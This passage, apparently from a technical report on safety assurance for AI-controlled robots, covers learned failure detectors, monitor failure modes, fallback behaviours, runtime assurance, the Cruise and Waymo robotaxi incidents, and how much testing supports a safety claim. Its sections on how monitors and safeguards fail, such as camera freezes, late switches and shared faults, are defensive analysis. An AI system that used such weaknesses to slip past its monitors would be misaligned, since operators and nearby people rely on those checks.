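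However, always predicting failure would have scored 0.77 in the same test. With π0, always predicting failure scored 0.73, the original SAFE detector 0.41 and the improved one 0.54. These detectors may still be useful, because F1 gives no credit for raising no alarm on successful runs, so constant alarms score well when most runs fail. But the comparison shows how little a detector may add once conditions have changed. Rajaprakash and colleagues also say their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

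### What the detectors achieved

The next table gives some of the main results on seen and unseen tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. The different measures can't be compared directly.

| Source | Robot and policy | Measure | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Three VLAs, simulation | ROC-AUC | 81% | 78% |
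| Ma and colleagues | π0, 500 simulated runs | ROC-AUC | 86% | 82% |
| Ma and colleagues | OpenVLA, 500 simulated runs | ROC-AUC | 51% | 50% |
| Park and colleagues | π0.5, real xArm 6, cube tasks | Balanced accuracy | 97% | 91% |
| Park and colleagues | π0.5, real xArm 6, kitchen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Real robot, eight tasks | Failures caught in time | 48% | 26% |

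Park and colleagues' results on a real arm are the most encouraging, but they come from thresholds that allow false alarms in 15–25% of successful runs. Their detector, a probe, reached only 71% on unseen tasks in a harder simulation. In simulation, the probe took a thousandth of a second per step and reached 84% balanced accuracy, while a general vision-language model watching the video took 2.3 seconds per step and reached 71%.

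Results for the same detector can vary a lot between papers. One version of the SAFE detector, tested with the open-source VLA OpenVLA on a standard set of ten simulated tasks, scored 73% on unseen tasks in Gu and colleagues' own paper and 55% in Ma and colleagues' paper. One difference is that Gu and colleagues trained on seven of the ten tasks and Ma and colleagues on three. An assessor should therefore treat any published score as specific to its test set-up and repeat the measurement on the robot in question.

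The two detectors from Römer's teams have no comparable split into seen and unseen tasks. The 2025 detector, tested on policies trained for a single task, caught 91% of failures with its best threshold but interrupted 35% of successful runs. The conformal guarantee does not cover that threshold. With a threshold that the guarantee covers, the detector caught 72% of failures and interrupted 16% of successful runs. The 2026 method reached 72% balanced accuracy across two simulations and three real tasks. It interrupted 19% of successful runs, which, given its balanced accuracy, implies that it caught about 63% of failures.

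### Did the alarm come in time?

Most of these measures count an alarm as correct even if it sounds after the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues used an AI model to label 3,180 runs and mark the moment of failure in each failed one, then counted only alarms at or before that moment. On the real robot, their detector caught 48% of failures in time on seen tasks and 26% on an unseen one, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Sounding the alarm at the start of randomly chosen runs would average 20%. The stricter count probably explains much of the gap between these figures and those of Park and colleagues, although the robots and tasks also differed.

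Other teams report better timing. Park and colleagues' alarms came close to the labelled start of the failure on average, although training used no timing labels. Ma and colleagues' detector, at its most accurate threshold, raised the alarm before the average start of failure. These averages can hide late alarms, because a very early alarm in one run offsets a late one in another.

Examples from a real robot are less reassuring. *SAFE* includes tests on a Franka arm with 13 tasks and 780 runs. In the two failed runs the paper illustrates, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. An alarm after a freeze is still useful because nothing gets worse while the arm stands still, but after a slip the attendant can only use it to know where to look.

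### A thousand picks

These rates are easier to judge as counts. In an invented example of 1,000 picks, the policy fails in 5% of picks, and the detector catches 90% of the failures but raises a false alarm in 10% of the good picks.

- Failures: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50
- Undetected failures: 50 × 0.10 = 5
- Needless stops: 950 × 0.10 = 95

Only 45 of the detector's 140 alarms (32%) are real. At 600 picks an hour, the arm would stop for a false alarm almost once a minute. If 15 of the 45 real alarms came too late to help, 20 of the 50 failures would pass without a useful warning.

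With failure rate p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is:

P(failure | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If the policy improves until it fails in only 0.1% of picks and the detector stays the same, 1,000 picks will include one failure and about 100 needless stops. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will then be real. As the policy improves, the detector must also become much better, or most of its stops will be needless.

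Real detectors would currently do worse than the invented one. If the 2025 detector from Römer and colleagues performed at its measured rates, the sensitive threshold would produce about 330 needless stops and four or five undetected failures over the original 1,000 picks. The less sensitive threshold would produce about 150 needless stops and 14 undetected failures. The better choice depends on how much harm a failure would do. A warehouse might accept 14 undetected failures to avoid 180 needless stops if the robot is handling shoeboxes, but not if it is handling bottles of acid.

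### How monitors fail

Monitors can also fail, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several ways: incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts. Too many alerts are a problem in the example because an attendant who has cleared 95 needless stops is likely to restart the arm without checking the next one, which may be real.

A probe inside the policy also depends on the policy's cameras, so it can miss a camera fault. If an image feed freezes on a picture of a tidy bin, the policy acts on an outdated picture and the probe may still give a low failure score. The simple check on image age is therefore worth keeping, because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. A policy update can also change the features that the probe reads, so the old threshold may no longer apply.

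Some monitors slow the robot down. The two-copy method from Römer and colleagues adds 89 milliseconds to each calculation, so each one takes about one and a half times as long. A faster version adds 29 milliseconds, but balanced accuracy on the real tasks falls from 73% to 68%.

Designers therefore have to specify what happens when a monitor stops working. For the warehouse arm, the controller could pause the arm when the failure score is missing, as it does when the score is high. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also calls for testing safeguards as part of the robot. Assessors inject faults such as delayed processing, false time stamps and lost network connections, then measure how many faults the monitor detects, how quickly it responds, how often it interrupts work that is going well and whether its response physically prevents the harm.

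### What this supports at T2, T3 and T4

Conventional monitors can do much of what T2 requires. A learned failure detector would be a useful addition for tasks like those in its training data, provided that the warehouse measures the detector's error rates in its own cell. The person standing by may notice failures that the detector misses. Needless stops mainly waste labour, as long as they don't lead people to ignore alarms.

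At T3 the alarm also has to come early enough to act on. The reported results could support part of a T3 claim for failures that develop slowly, such as the gripper closing on air, where the arm can still try again a second later. They give much less support for fast failures, such as a box slipping out of the gripper, especially once the time needed to stop is included. A sensor that measures grip force directly would be better for these failures. For both kinds, the assessor needs to know what share of failures the detector catches before the deadline, which neither ROC-AUC nor balanced accuracy measures.

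None of these results would support T4 on its own. In the invented example, five undetected failures per 1,000 picks come to three an hour, with nobody nearby to notice them. The warehouse would have to show that each of those failures is harmless or that something else contains it. T4 also requires protection that still works when the learned model fails, and a probe that reads the model's internal features would fail with it.

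## What must the robot do when it can no longer continue safely?

An alarm only helps if the robot has something safe to do next. The goal is to reach a minimum-risk condition, the state that best limits further harm once normal operation has ended. For the warehouse arm, this usually means standing still. When the safety controller cuts the power, brakes clamp the joints. Bolts hold the base to the floor, so the arm can't tip over.

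A humanoid robot can't rest like this while it is upright. Its motors correct its balance many times a second, and without power it falls. A rigid body 1.7 metres tall that is already leaning by five degrees hits the floor in a little over a second, with its top moving at about seven metres per second. Someone who presses the emergency stop while standing beside a walking humanoid may therefore cause it to fall on them.

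Robots that support people have a similar problem. If a care robot loses power while lifting a patient out of bed, the patient falls unless brakes hold the joints. If they do, the patient hangs in the air until somebody comes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds the case of a robot holding a hot or fragile object. Even a fixed arm can stop in the wrong place, for instance if its brakes lock while it is pinning someone's hand against the bin.

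### Alternatives to stopping

The paper lists several other responses. Each one depends on some part of the robot still working:

| Response | When it fits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | A person is approaching but is still some way off | A speed limit that the policy cannot override |
| Retreat | The arm is above a moving conveyor or close to a person | A path that is known to be clear |
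| Unloading | The robot is holding something hot, heavy or fragile | A surface within reach and a grip that will last until then |
| Stable support | The robot is balancing or bearing someone's weight | Motors, balance control and battery power |
| Reduced operation | One sensor or skill has failed and the others still work | A tested list of what the robot may still do |
| Handover to a person | The problem needs judgement and can wait | Someone with the information, access and time to act |

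A humanoid can also lower itself before anything goes wrong. The American company Agility Robotics unveiled its Digit 5 humanoid in September as a machine that can work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* that the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling gives the robot less far to fall, but it needs power and working balance control to get down, so kneeling is a better response to an approaching person than to a dead battery.

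Engineers have to reserve resources for the fallback. A mobile robot that uses its last charge to finish a delivery has no power left to retreat. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends that robots accept a task only if they have enough power both to complete it and to recover safely. It also recommends limiting automatic retries. An arm that regrasps a crushed box ten times may do more damage than the original failure. Before normal work resumes, someone has to resolve the cause of the failure and renew the robot's permission to continue.

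### How much time there is

Any of these responses can come too late. The timing condition for T3 is easier to apply with the response split into a decision and a movement:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(left)

Once a hazard arises, the robot has to detect it, choose a response and complete the movement, including any braking, before harm becomes unavoidable. Engineers should assume the slowest credible time for each step, because a stop that usually takes 0.4 seconds but occasionally takes two will eventually take two when someone is in the way.

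For industrial robots, engineers turn the same condition into a distance. ISO 10218-2:2025, the international standard for installing industrial robots, includes a method called speed and separation monitoring, which comes from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. The robot must begin to stop before the gap between it and a person shrinks below S:

S = v(h) × (T(r) + T(s)) + v(r) × T(r) + B + C + Z

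Here v(h) is the person's speed and v(r) is the robot's speed towards them. T(r) is the reaction time, from when the person comes too close until braking starts, and T(s) is the time the robot then needs to stop. B is how far the robot travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand or foot can reach in before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.3 seconds, and the arm then stops in 0.5 seconds at constant deceleration.

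- Person's movement: 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.28 m
- Arm's movement before braking: 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m
- Arm's movement while braking: 1.0 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 m

The total is 1.83 metres, before the sensor allowances. If the reaction takes one second longer, the person walks another 1.6 metres and the arm moves another metre, so the distance grows to 4.43 metres.

If the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second whenever someone enters the aisle, it can stop in an eighth of a second with the same braking strength, and the distance falls to about 0.77 metres. The arm can therefore keep working with people much closer.

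### A simple controller behind the complex one

The learned policy shouldn't control the fallback, since the policy may be what has failed. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described a design called Simplex, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers have verified thoroughly. If the complex controller is about to put the system in danger, the simple one takes over. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. This approach is now called runtime assurance.

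The hard part is deciding when to switch. Let R be the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can still reach safety without breaking a limit on the way. If the monitor checks the system every Δ seconds, the complex controller may stay in charge only if:

x(t + Δ) ∈ R for every state x it could reach by the next check

Suppose the arm is moving towards a fence at its top speed of one metre per second. It brakes at two metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the arm can travel another 0.1 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to hand over control when the fence is 0.35 metres away.

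ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, describes the same arrangement for AI systems. The backup can be an alternative controller built without AI, or a power cut. A power cut would suit the warehouse arm but not an upright humanoid. The report also warns that a system's inertia or instability can carry it into danger even after the backup has taken over, so the monitor has to confirm that the system can still reach a safe state.

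Engineers can also leave the policy in charge but limit what it may do, which the report calls a safety cage. If the limits are too tight, the learned component ends up imitating the limiter and adds little. Fixed limits on commands also work poorly for machines with momentum. For example, an arm moving at half a metre per second needs about six centimetres to stop, so capping it at that speed won't keep it from hitting a fence two centimetres away. Barrier functions avoid this problem by calculating a region that the machine cannot leave under any permitted command. These regions are usually conservative and don't actively steer the machine back towards safety, so the report suggests using them to trigger a switch to a conventional controller.

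Simplex has three main weak points:

- **Wrong state estimates.** If the camera places the fence 20 centimetres too far away, the monitor switches when the real distance is only 0.15 metres, and the arm hits the fence at about 0.6 metres per second. If engineers know that the error never exceeds five centimetres, they can switch at 0.40 metres instead. But they have to know the limit of the error.
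- **A late switch.** If the handover takes 0.2 seconds longer than planned, the arm travels the same 20 centimetres and hits the fence just as hard.
- **Shared faults.** Two controllers that read the same camera or draw on the same power supply can fail together. The monitor may also share the policy's blind spots if engineers built it with machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows such monitors, but developers then have to consider how independent they are from the main system.

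The design also assumes that a simple, trustworthy backup exists. Braking an arm is simple, but a backup that has to catch a slipping box or keep a humanoid upright on a wet floor may be nearly as hard to verify as the policy.

### When the fallback is a person

Up to T3, the fallback may include a person. People are good at interpreting ambiguous orders, authorising unusual actions and choosing how to clear a jam. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* considers them too slow to respond to many collisions, unwanted contacts and losses of balance. Most drivers respond to an obvious hazard directly ahead within 1.5 seconds, according to research cited in a regulatory filing by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024). If stopping the arm depended on an attendant who never looked away and reacted in 1.5 seconds, the separation distance would still be 4.95 metres.

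A remote operator who joins halfway through a problem needs longer to take over. The robot has to show the operator what it was doing, what went wrong, which actions are still available and how much time is left. The system should also record who is in control and whether the operator has accepted the handover, because otherwise each side may wait for the other to act. An assessor can test this by timing real handovers on a busy shift when the network is slow.

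Levels 3 and 4 of SAE J3016, the standard classification of driving automation, also differ in who is responsible for the fallback. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car must reach a minimal risk condition without help from anyone inside. T3 and T4 differ similarly, since only T3 may rely on a person to respond in time.

However, an SAE level describes who is responsible for the fallback by design, while a T level also requires evidence that the fallback works. A car designed to handle every fallback on its own is at Level 4 even if the fallback is poor, but it wouldn't reach T4. SAE's minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk does not have to be the lowest possible, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

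### The Cruise crash

Koopman's example is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car was braking but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h).

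The pullover was the fallback, meant to get the car out of traffic. An analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, included in Cruise's filing, found that the car had misclassified the crash. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used by the collision software detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It therefore recorded a side impact, which called for a move to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognizing this.

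A separate fallback ended the dragging. Cruise graded faults by how much driving ability remained. A car with the mildest faults finished its shift. With more serious faults, it returned to base, pulled over or slowed gradually to a stop, and in the worst case it stopped quickly in its lane. The trapped pedestrian made one rear wheel turn differently from the others. The software registered this as a fault and stopped the car, still without detecting that anyone was underneath. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

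Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them, and that no car should move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone who may be underneath.

The time condition supports this argument. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where waiting a few seconds would mostly have delayed traffic. There was time for a person to check the camera images, which showed the woman's legs throughout. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move so readily because the public had criticized its cars for blocking streets.

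Cruise later recalled 950 cars. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a car might pull over after some crashes "instead of remaining stationary".

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, so fault trials limited to cutting cables and blinding cameras would have missed this problem. Testers also need to give the fallback false information about what has just happened and check whether its response makes things worse.

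### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis in the same city have also had the opposite problem, standing still when they should have moved. A power cut on 20 December 2025 blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

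Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

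A queue of requests for remote help can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day they receive five a minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, 400 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the newest request will wait another 20 minutes for an answer.

Stopped cars can also trap each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every car as a separate case.

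A warehouse could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one attendant looks after 20 arms and needs 30 seconds for each, a network failure that stops all of them leaves the last one waiting ten minutes. An arm that holds a box and calls for help might meet the time condition on an ordinary day but miss it badly during such a failure. A T3 claim therefore needs response times for simultaneous failures, because times measured from single faults would greatly underestimate the wait.

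Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was smaller. It is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but if it means fewer confirmations, it also removes some human checks. Waymo would then need evidence that the cars judge these junctions well without those checks.

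### The missing standard for robots that can fall

Self-balancing industrial robots still have no international safety standard of their own, according to a notice from the MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes these robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover robots in industrial settings.

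ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, open for comments from the committee's members. It still needs a wider vote and final approval. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. On that timetable, ISO would publish the standard around mid-2028.

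The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only to workplaces where the public has no or restricted access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. A planned second part will cover how companies install such robots for particular jobs.

According to Novanta, the central question is how to design safety systems for machines that can lose their stability. The standard will have to specify what an emergency stop should do when cutting the power makes the robot fall. One option is to keep the balance motors running until the robot has knelt or sat down. But then its balance control becomes part of the emergency stop, and someone has to show that it is reliable enough for a safety function. The drafters also have to decide what the robot must do when a controlled descent is impossible,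 for instance after a sudden loss of all power.

Under the separation formula, the danger ends when the robot stops, but a humanoid can still fall over. If one 1.7 metres tall stopped as quickly as the arm in the earlier example and then fell towards an approaching person, its body would reach another 1.7 metres. The person could also walk about two metres closer during the fall. The required distance would rise from 1.83 metres to about 5.5 metres, more than many warehouse aisles could provide. A robot that reliably kneels instead of falling could work much closer to people, but until there is a standard, its maker and the assessor have to agree on what counts as reliable.

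## How much testing justifies a claim about a robot?

Monitors and fallbacks need evidence that they work, and so does the robot as a whole. The most direct evidence comes from trials, but someone has to decide what to count in them. Task success is not enough, because an arm can get a shoebox into its carton after knocking three others onto the floor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sorts trials into four outcomes:

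- **Safe success:** the arm delivers the box without an unacceptable violation.
- **Safe failure:** the arm doesn't deliver the box, but it does no harm and can recover, for instance by setting the box down and calling for help.
- **Unsafe success:** the arm delivers the box but breaks a limit on the way, such as a limit on force.
- **Unsafe failure:** the arm doesn't deliver the box and also causes harm or unacceptable risk, for instance by throwing the box.

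The safe-success rate is the number of safe successes divided by the number of trials. Here are invented results for two arms, each with 100 trials:

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 90 | 78 |
| Unsafe success | 0 | 12 |
| Safe failure | 9 | 4 |
| Unsafe failure | 1 | 6 |
| Task success | 90% | 90% |
| Safe-success rate | 90% | 78% |
| Trials with a violation | 1% | 18% |

The two arms have the same task success, but Arm B breaks a limit 18 times as often. The safe-success rate can also mislead, because an arm with 78 safe successes and 22 safe failures would match Arm B's 78% without any violations. An assessor therefore needs all four counts. According to the paper, evaluators should also report the severity of each violation and separate justified stops from needless ones.

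Robot evaluations rarely separate unsafe runs from harmless failures. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight AI systems on four kinds of robot. In one part of the study, evaluators could end any run that risked damaging the robot or the objects around it. These runs counted as failures, as did runs in which the gripper simply missed an object. Evaluators stopped two sets of 25 trials for safety reasons, one after a single trial and the other after nine, and the trials left unrun were scored as zero. The paper discloses this, but readers couldn't tell from the success rates alone.

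### What a clean record can show

If an arm has probability p of a violation on each trial, the chance that it completes n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, 50 clean trials in a row would happen only about 0.5% of the time, so such a record makes 10% very implausible. If p were 1%, they would happen 61% of the time, so the record can't rule out 1%.

The usual cut-off is 95% confidence. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one that would give a clean record 5% of the time:

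(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is very close to 3/n.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Engineers can't discard a trial because it had a violation, and even one violation weakens the result considerably. One violation in 50 trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate from 5.8% to 9.1%. With one violation, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299.

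At 600 picks an hour, the warehouse arm needs about five hours to make the 2,995 picks that test a claim that it drops or crushes at most one box in a thousand. Testing a claim about injuries takes much longer. To show that a dangerous event happens at most once per million hours, engineers need about 3 million hours without one. That would take one arm 342 years, or 100 arms nearly three and a half years, running nonstop. One event per million hours is the highest rate that PL d, the grade of the arm's protective stop, allows.

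### When the numbers don't apply

The formula assumes that trials are independent and conditions stay the same. Suppose engineers arrange the boxes in 30 ways and run each arrangement ten times. If the arrangement determines whether the arm succeeds, they have 30 independent trials, not 300. If none fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

The person running the test can also change the result. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an online service that lets researchers test policies on real robots. The team compared different kinds of testers on two tasks. Testers who had built the model, and wanted it to do well, gradually moved the objects to positions where it tended to succeed. In the team's experience, the measured success rate for the same model, task and props could range from 0% to 100%.

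Yakefu and colleagues overlay a reference photograph on the live camera image, and testers move the objects until the two match. This makes results easier to repeat, but it limits the trials to the positions in the photographs. Boxes in a warehouse bin can lie at any angle.

A test result may not hold when conditions change. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies in simulation, with some tasks run in both standard scenes and scenes with random backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects. The top policy in the standard scenes scored 22 points there but only 1.6 in the random ones. Even the top policy in the random scenes scored two thirds lower there than in the standard ones.

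People also make mistakes when they score trials. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025), a second group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot runs and disagreed with the first group about success in 2.3% of cases. If observers missed violations at a similar rate, their records could not support a claim of 0.1%. Force sensors and position logs would be a better basis for it.

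### How many trials researchers run

Limited time and equipment often restrict robot manipulation tests to 10–60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). Several recent evaluations are much larger. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and run two anonymous policies one after the other. They collected 612 comparisons, and 4,284 runs in all.

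A bounded claim is about one system doing one task, so the totals overstate the evidence for it. The last column below shows how high the violation rate could still be if one policy had no violations in any of its trials on one task.

| Evaluation | Real-robot trials | Per policy and task | Limit if all were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atreya and colleagues | 4,284 runs, seven policies | No fixed number | Varies |
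| Yakefu and colleagues | 300 per policy, 30 tasks | 10 | 26% |
| Chen and colleagues | 180 per policy, 18 tasks | 10 | 26% |
| Toyota team | 1,800 runs | 50 in each condition | 5.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, trained for each task | 20 tasks | 25 | 11% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, no task training | 5,699 comparisons, each on its own task | 1 | 95% |

These studies are mainly meant to compare policies or measure progress, so it would be unfair to fault them for falling short of a safety claim. The Toyota team deliberately chose hard tasks, aiming for success rates of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Most policies also fail too often to produce a failure-free test record. The best policy that Chen and colleagues tested on real robots succeeded in 12.8% of trials, while skilled people operating the same robots by remote control succeeded every time.

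Small samples can make even comparisons between policies unreliable. A policy that succeeds in five of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The Toyota team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

Perfect scores are the easiest to misread, because the usual formula for standard error gives zero whenever every trial ends the same way. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one policy opened a drawer in all 25 of its trials, which the paper lists as 100% with a standard error of zero. But 25 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of 11%. The same policy, trained in the same way on the same robot, failed all 25 trials of putting a marker in a holder.

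Researchers can run fewer trials by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the answer is clear. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that doing this with scores for partial progress cuts the number of real trials by about 45%. In one case, 18 trials with such scores established a difference that would have taken 80 trials scored only as success or failure. The method saves many trials when comparing two policies, but it helps little with rare violations, because a partial score for packing a box contains no information about an accident that hasn't happened yet.

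### Other kinds of evidence

Trials are only part of what an assessor can use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes four kinds of evidence, shown here with examples for the warehouse arm:

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | A proof that the arm can always brake before it reaches the fence | Whether the real brakes and sensors match the model in the proof |
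| Statistical | At most 0.1% of picks break a limit, with 95% confidence | Whether the boxes in use resemble the sample |
| Empirical | Engineers cut the network during a lift, and the arm sets the box down | Faults and situations that nobody tried |
| Operational | Six months of logs, with every stop and near miss | Situations that never arose and events that nobody reported |

A proof that a robot arm will stop before it reaches a fence can cover every speed and starting position in the model, which no number of trials can do. But if the model is based on new brakes and the real ones have worn, the arm may still hit the fence. Operating records would show the wear if they included stopping distances.

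The different kinds of evidence can make up for each other's gaps, provided they don't share a weakness. If the proof, the trials and the logs all rely on one miscalibrated sensor, they can all be wrong. This is why the paper warns against adding them up into a single score.

### From simulation to a pilot

Engineers usually collect this evidence in stages, starting where mistakes are cheap. For the warehouse arm, the stages in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* might look like this:

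1. **Specification and formal analysis.** Engineers write down the limits and prove what they can about braking and reach.
2. **Offline tests.** The policy processes recorded images, and engineers check the motions it proposes. Nothing moves, so small errors can't build on each other.
3. **Simulation.** The policy controls a simulated arm, and each action affects what it sees next. Engineers can try thousands of boxes and lighting conditions overnight.
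4. **Hardware in the loop.** The real controller runs with a simulated cell, which exposes late messages and overloaded computers.
5. **Controlled physical tests.** The real arm handles real boxes, with friction, slipping and crushed cardboard.
6. **A limited pilot.** The arm fills live orders under supervision, with ordinary staff, deliveries and wear.

Results from one stage also affect testing in the others. If the arm drops damp boxes during the pilot, engineers should add damp boxes to the simulation and repeat the earlier tests.

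Simulation can underestimate a robot's success rate as well as overestimate it. In the Toyota team's study, two tasks had higher success rates on real robots than in simulation. For one of them, this was probably because the simulator stopped runs at a time limit, while human evaluators let the robot finish.

A method called SureSim corrects for such errors by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials both on the robot and in a matching simulation, then add many more in simulation alone. Their estimate of real performance is:

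estimate = average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) in the matched trials

If the simulated scores average 0.80 and the real robot scores 0.06 lower than the simulation in the matched trials, the estimate is 0.74. The method also gives a confidence interval. Adding simulated trials narrows this interval only up to a point, because more simulation can't remove the uncertainty that arises when the gap between real and simulated scores varies a lot from trial to trial.

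In one experiment, researchers tested a policy on 60 real objects, each from five starting positions, and then on up to 700 more objects that existed only in simulation. Adding the simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Matching this with real tests alone would have taken over 25% more of them. With a version of the vision-language-action model π0, the saving was about 20%. When the researchers left out one hard starting position, simulated and real scores no longer correlated, and adding simulation saved no real tests.

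Cutting real trials by 20–25% is useful because they are slow. But SureSim estimates average performance, and a robot with a good average can still commit rare violations. Even if the same reduction applied to testing for violations, which the paper doesn't examine, a 0.1% claim would need well over 2,000 real trials. Simulation may be more useful for finding dangerous situations, which engineers can then try on the real arm.

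### Why testing alone runs out

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how much testing self-driving cars would need. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour.

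*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes a more general argument. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failing. Supporting the airliner requirement by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

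The 50% figure is easy to check for trials. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before testing, then after n clean trials:

P(another n clean trials) = (n + 1) / (2n + 1)

After 50 clean trials, this comes to 50.5%. The chance of 500 more clean trials is just 9%.

Yet airliners do meet their target. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, besides testing, engineers analyse the hazards, keep the critical parts small and separate, and check the design against its requirements. They need a nearly complete understanding of how the critical parts work, which machine learning doesn't provide.

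Bloomfield and Rushby themselves give the best reply, which is that prior knowledge makes each test stronger evidence. Suppose engineers are 95% confident, from their analysis, that a system has no dangerous faults, and it then passes n hours of testing. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 5%, and even then another 10n hours without failure are likely.

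To see why, let x be the chance that a faulty system would pass the n hours of testing. It would pass those and 10n more with probability x¹¹. So after a clean test:

P(10n more clean hours) = (0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

The worst case is x ≈ 0.78, which still gives 96%, but most of that comes from the 95% the engineers started with. If they had started at 50%, the same clean test would guarantee only about 60%.

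The evidence can also build up during use. A new system first needs enough evidence to justify its first year, when few copies are running, and that year's experience then helps to justify the next. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure support the first 100,000 hours of operation. Ten robot arms could complete that test in six weeks, and the result would cover their first year of non-stop work.

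This helps much more with the protective stop than with the policy. Engineers understand the stop well enough to argue that it has no dangerous faults. They can't start out 95% confident that the policy never drops a box, because they have already seen it drop boxes. Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems with learned components may not qualify for conservative Bayesian inference.

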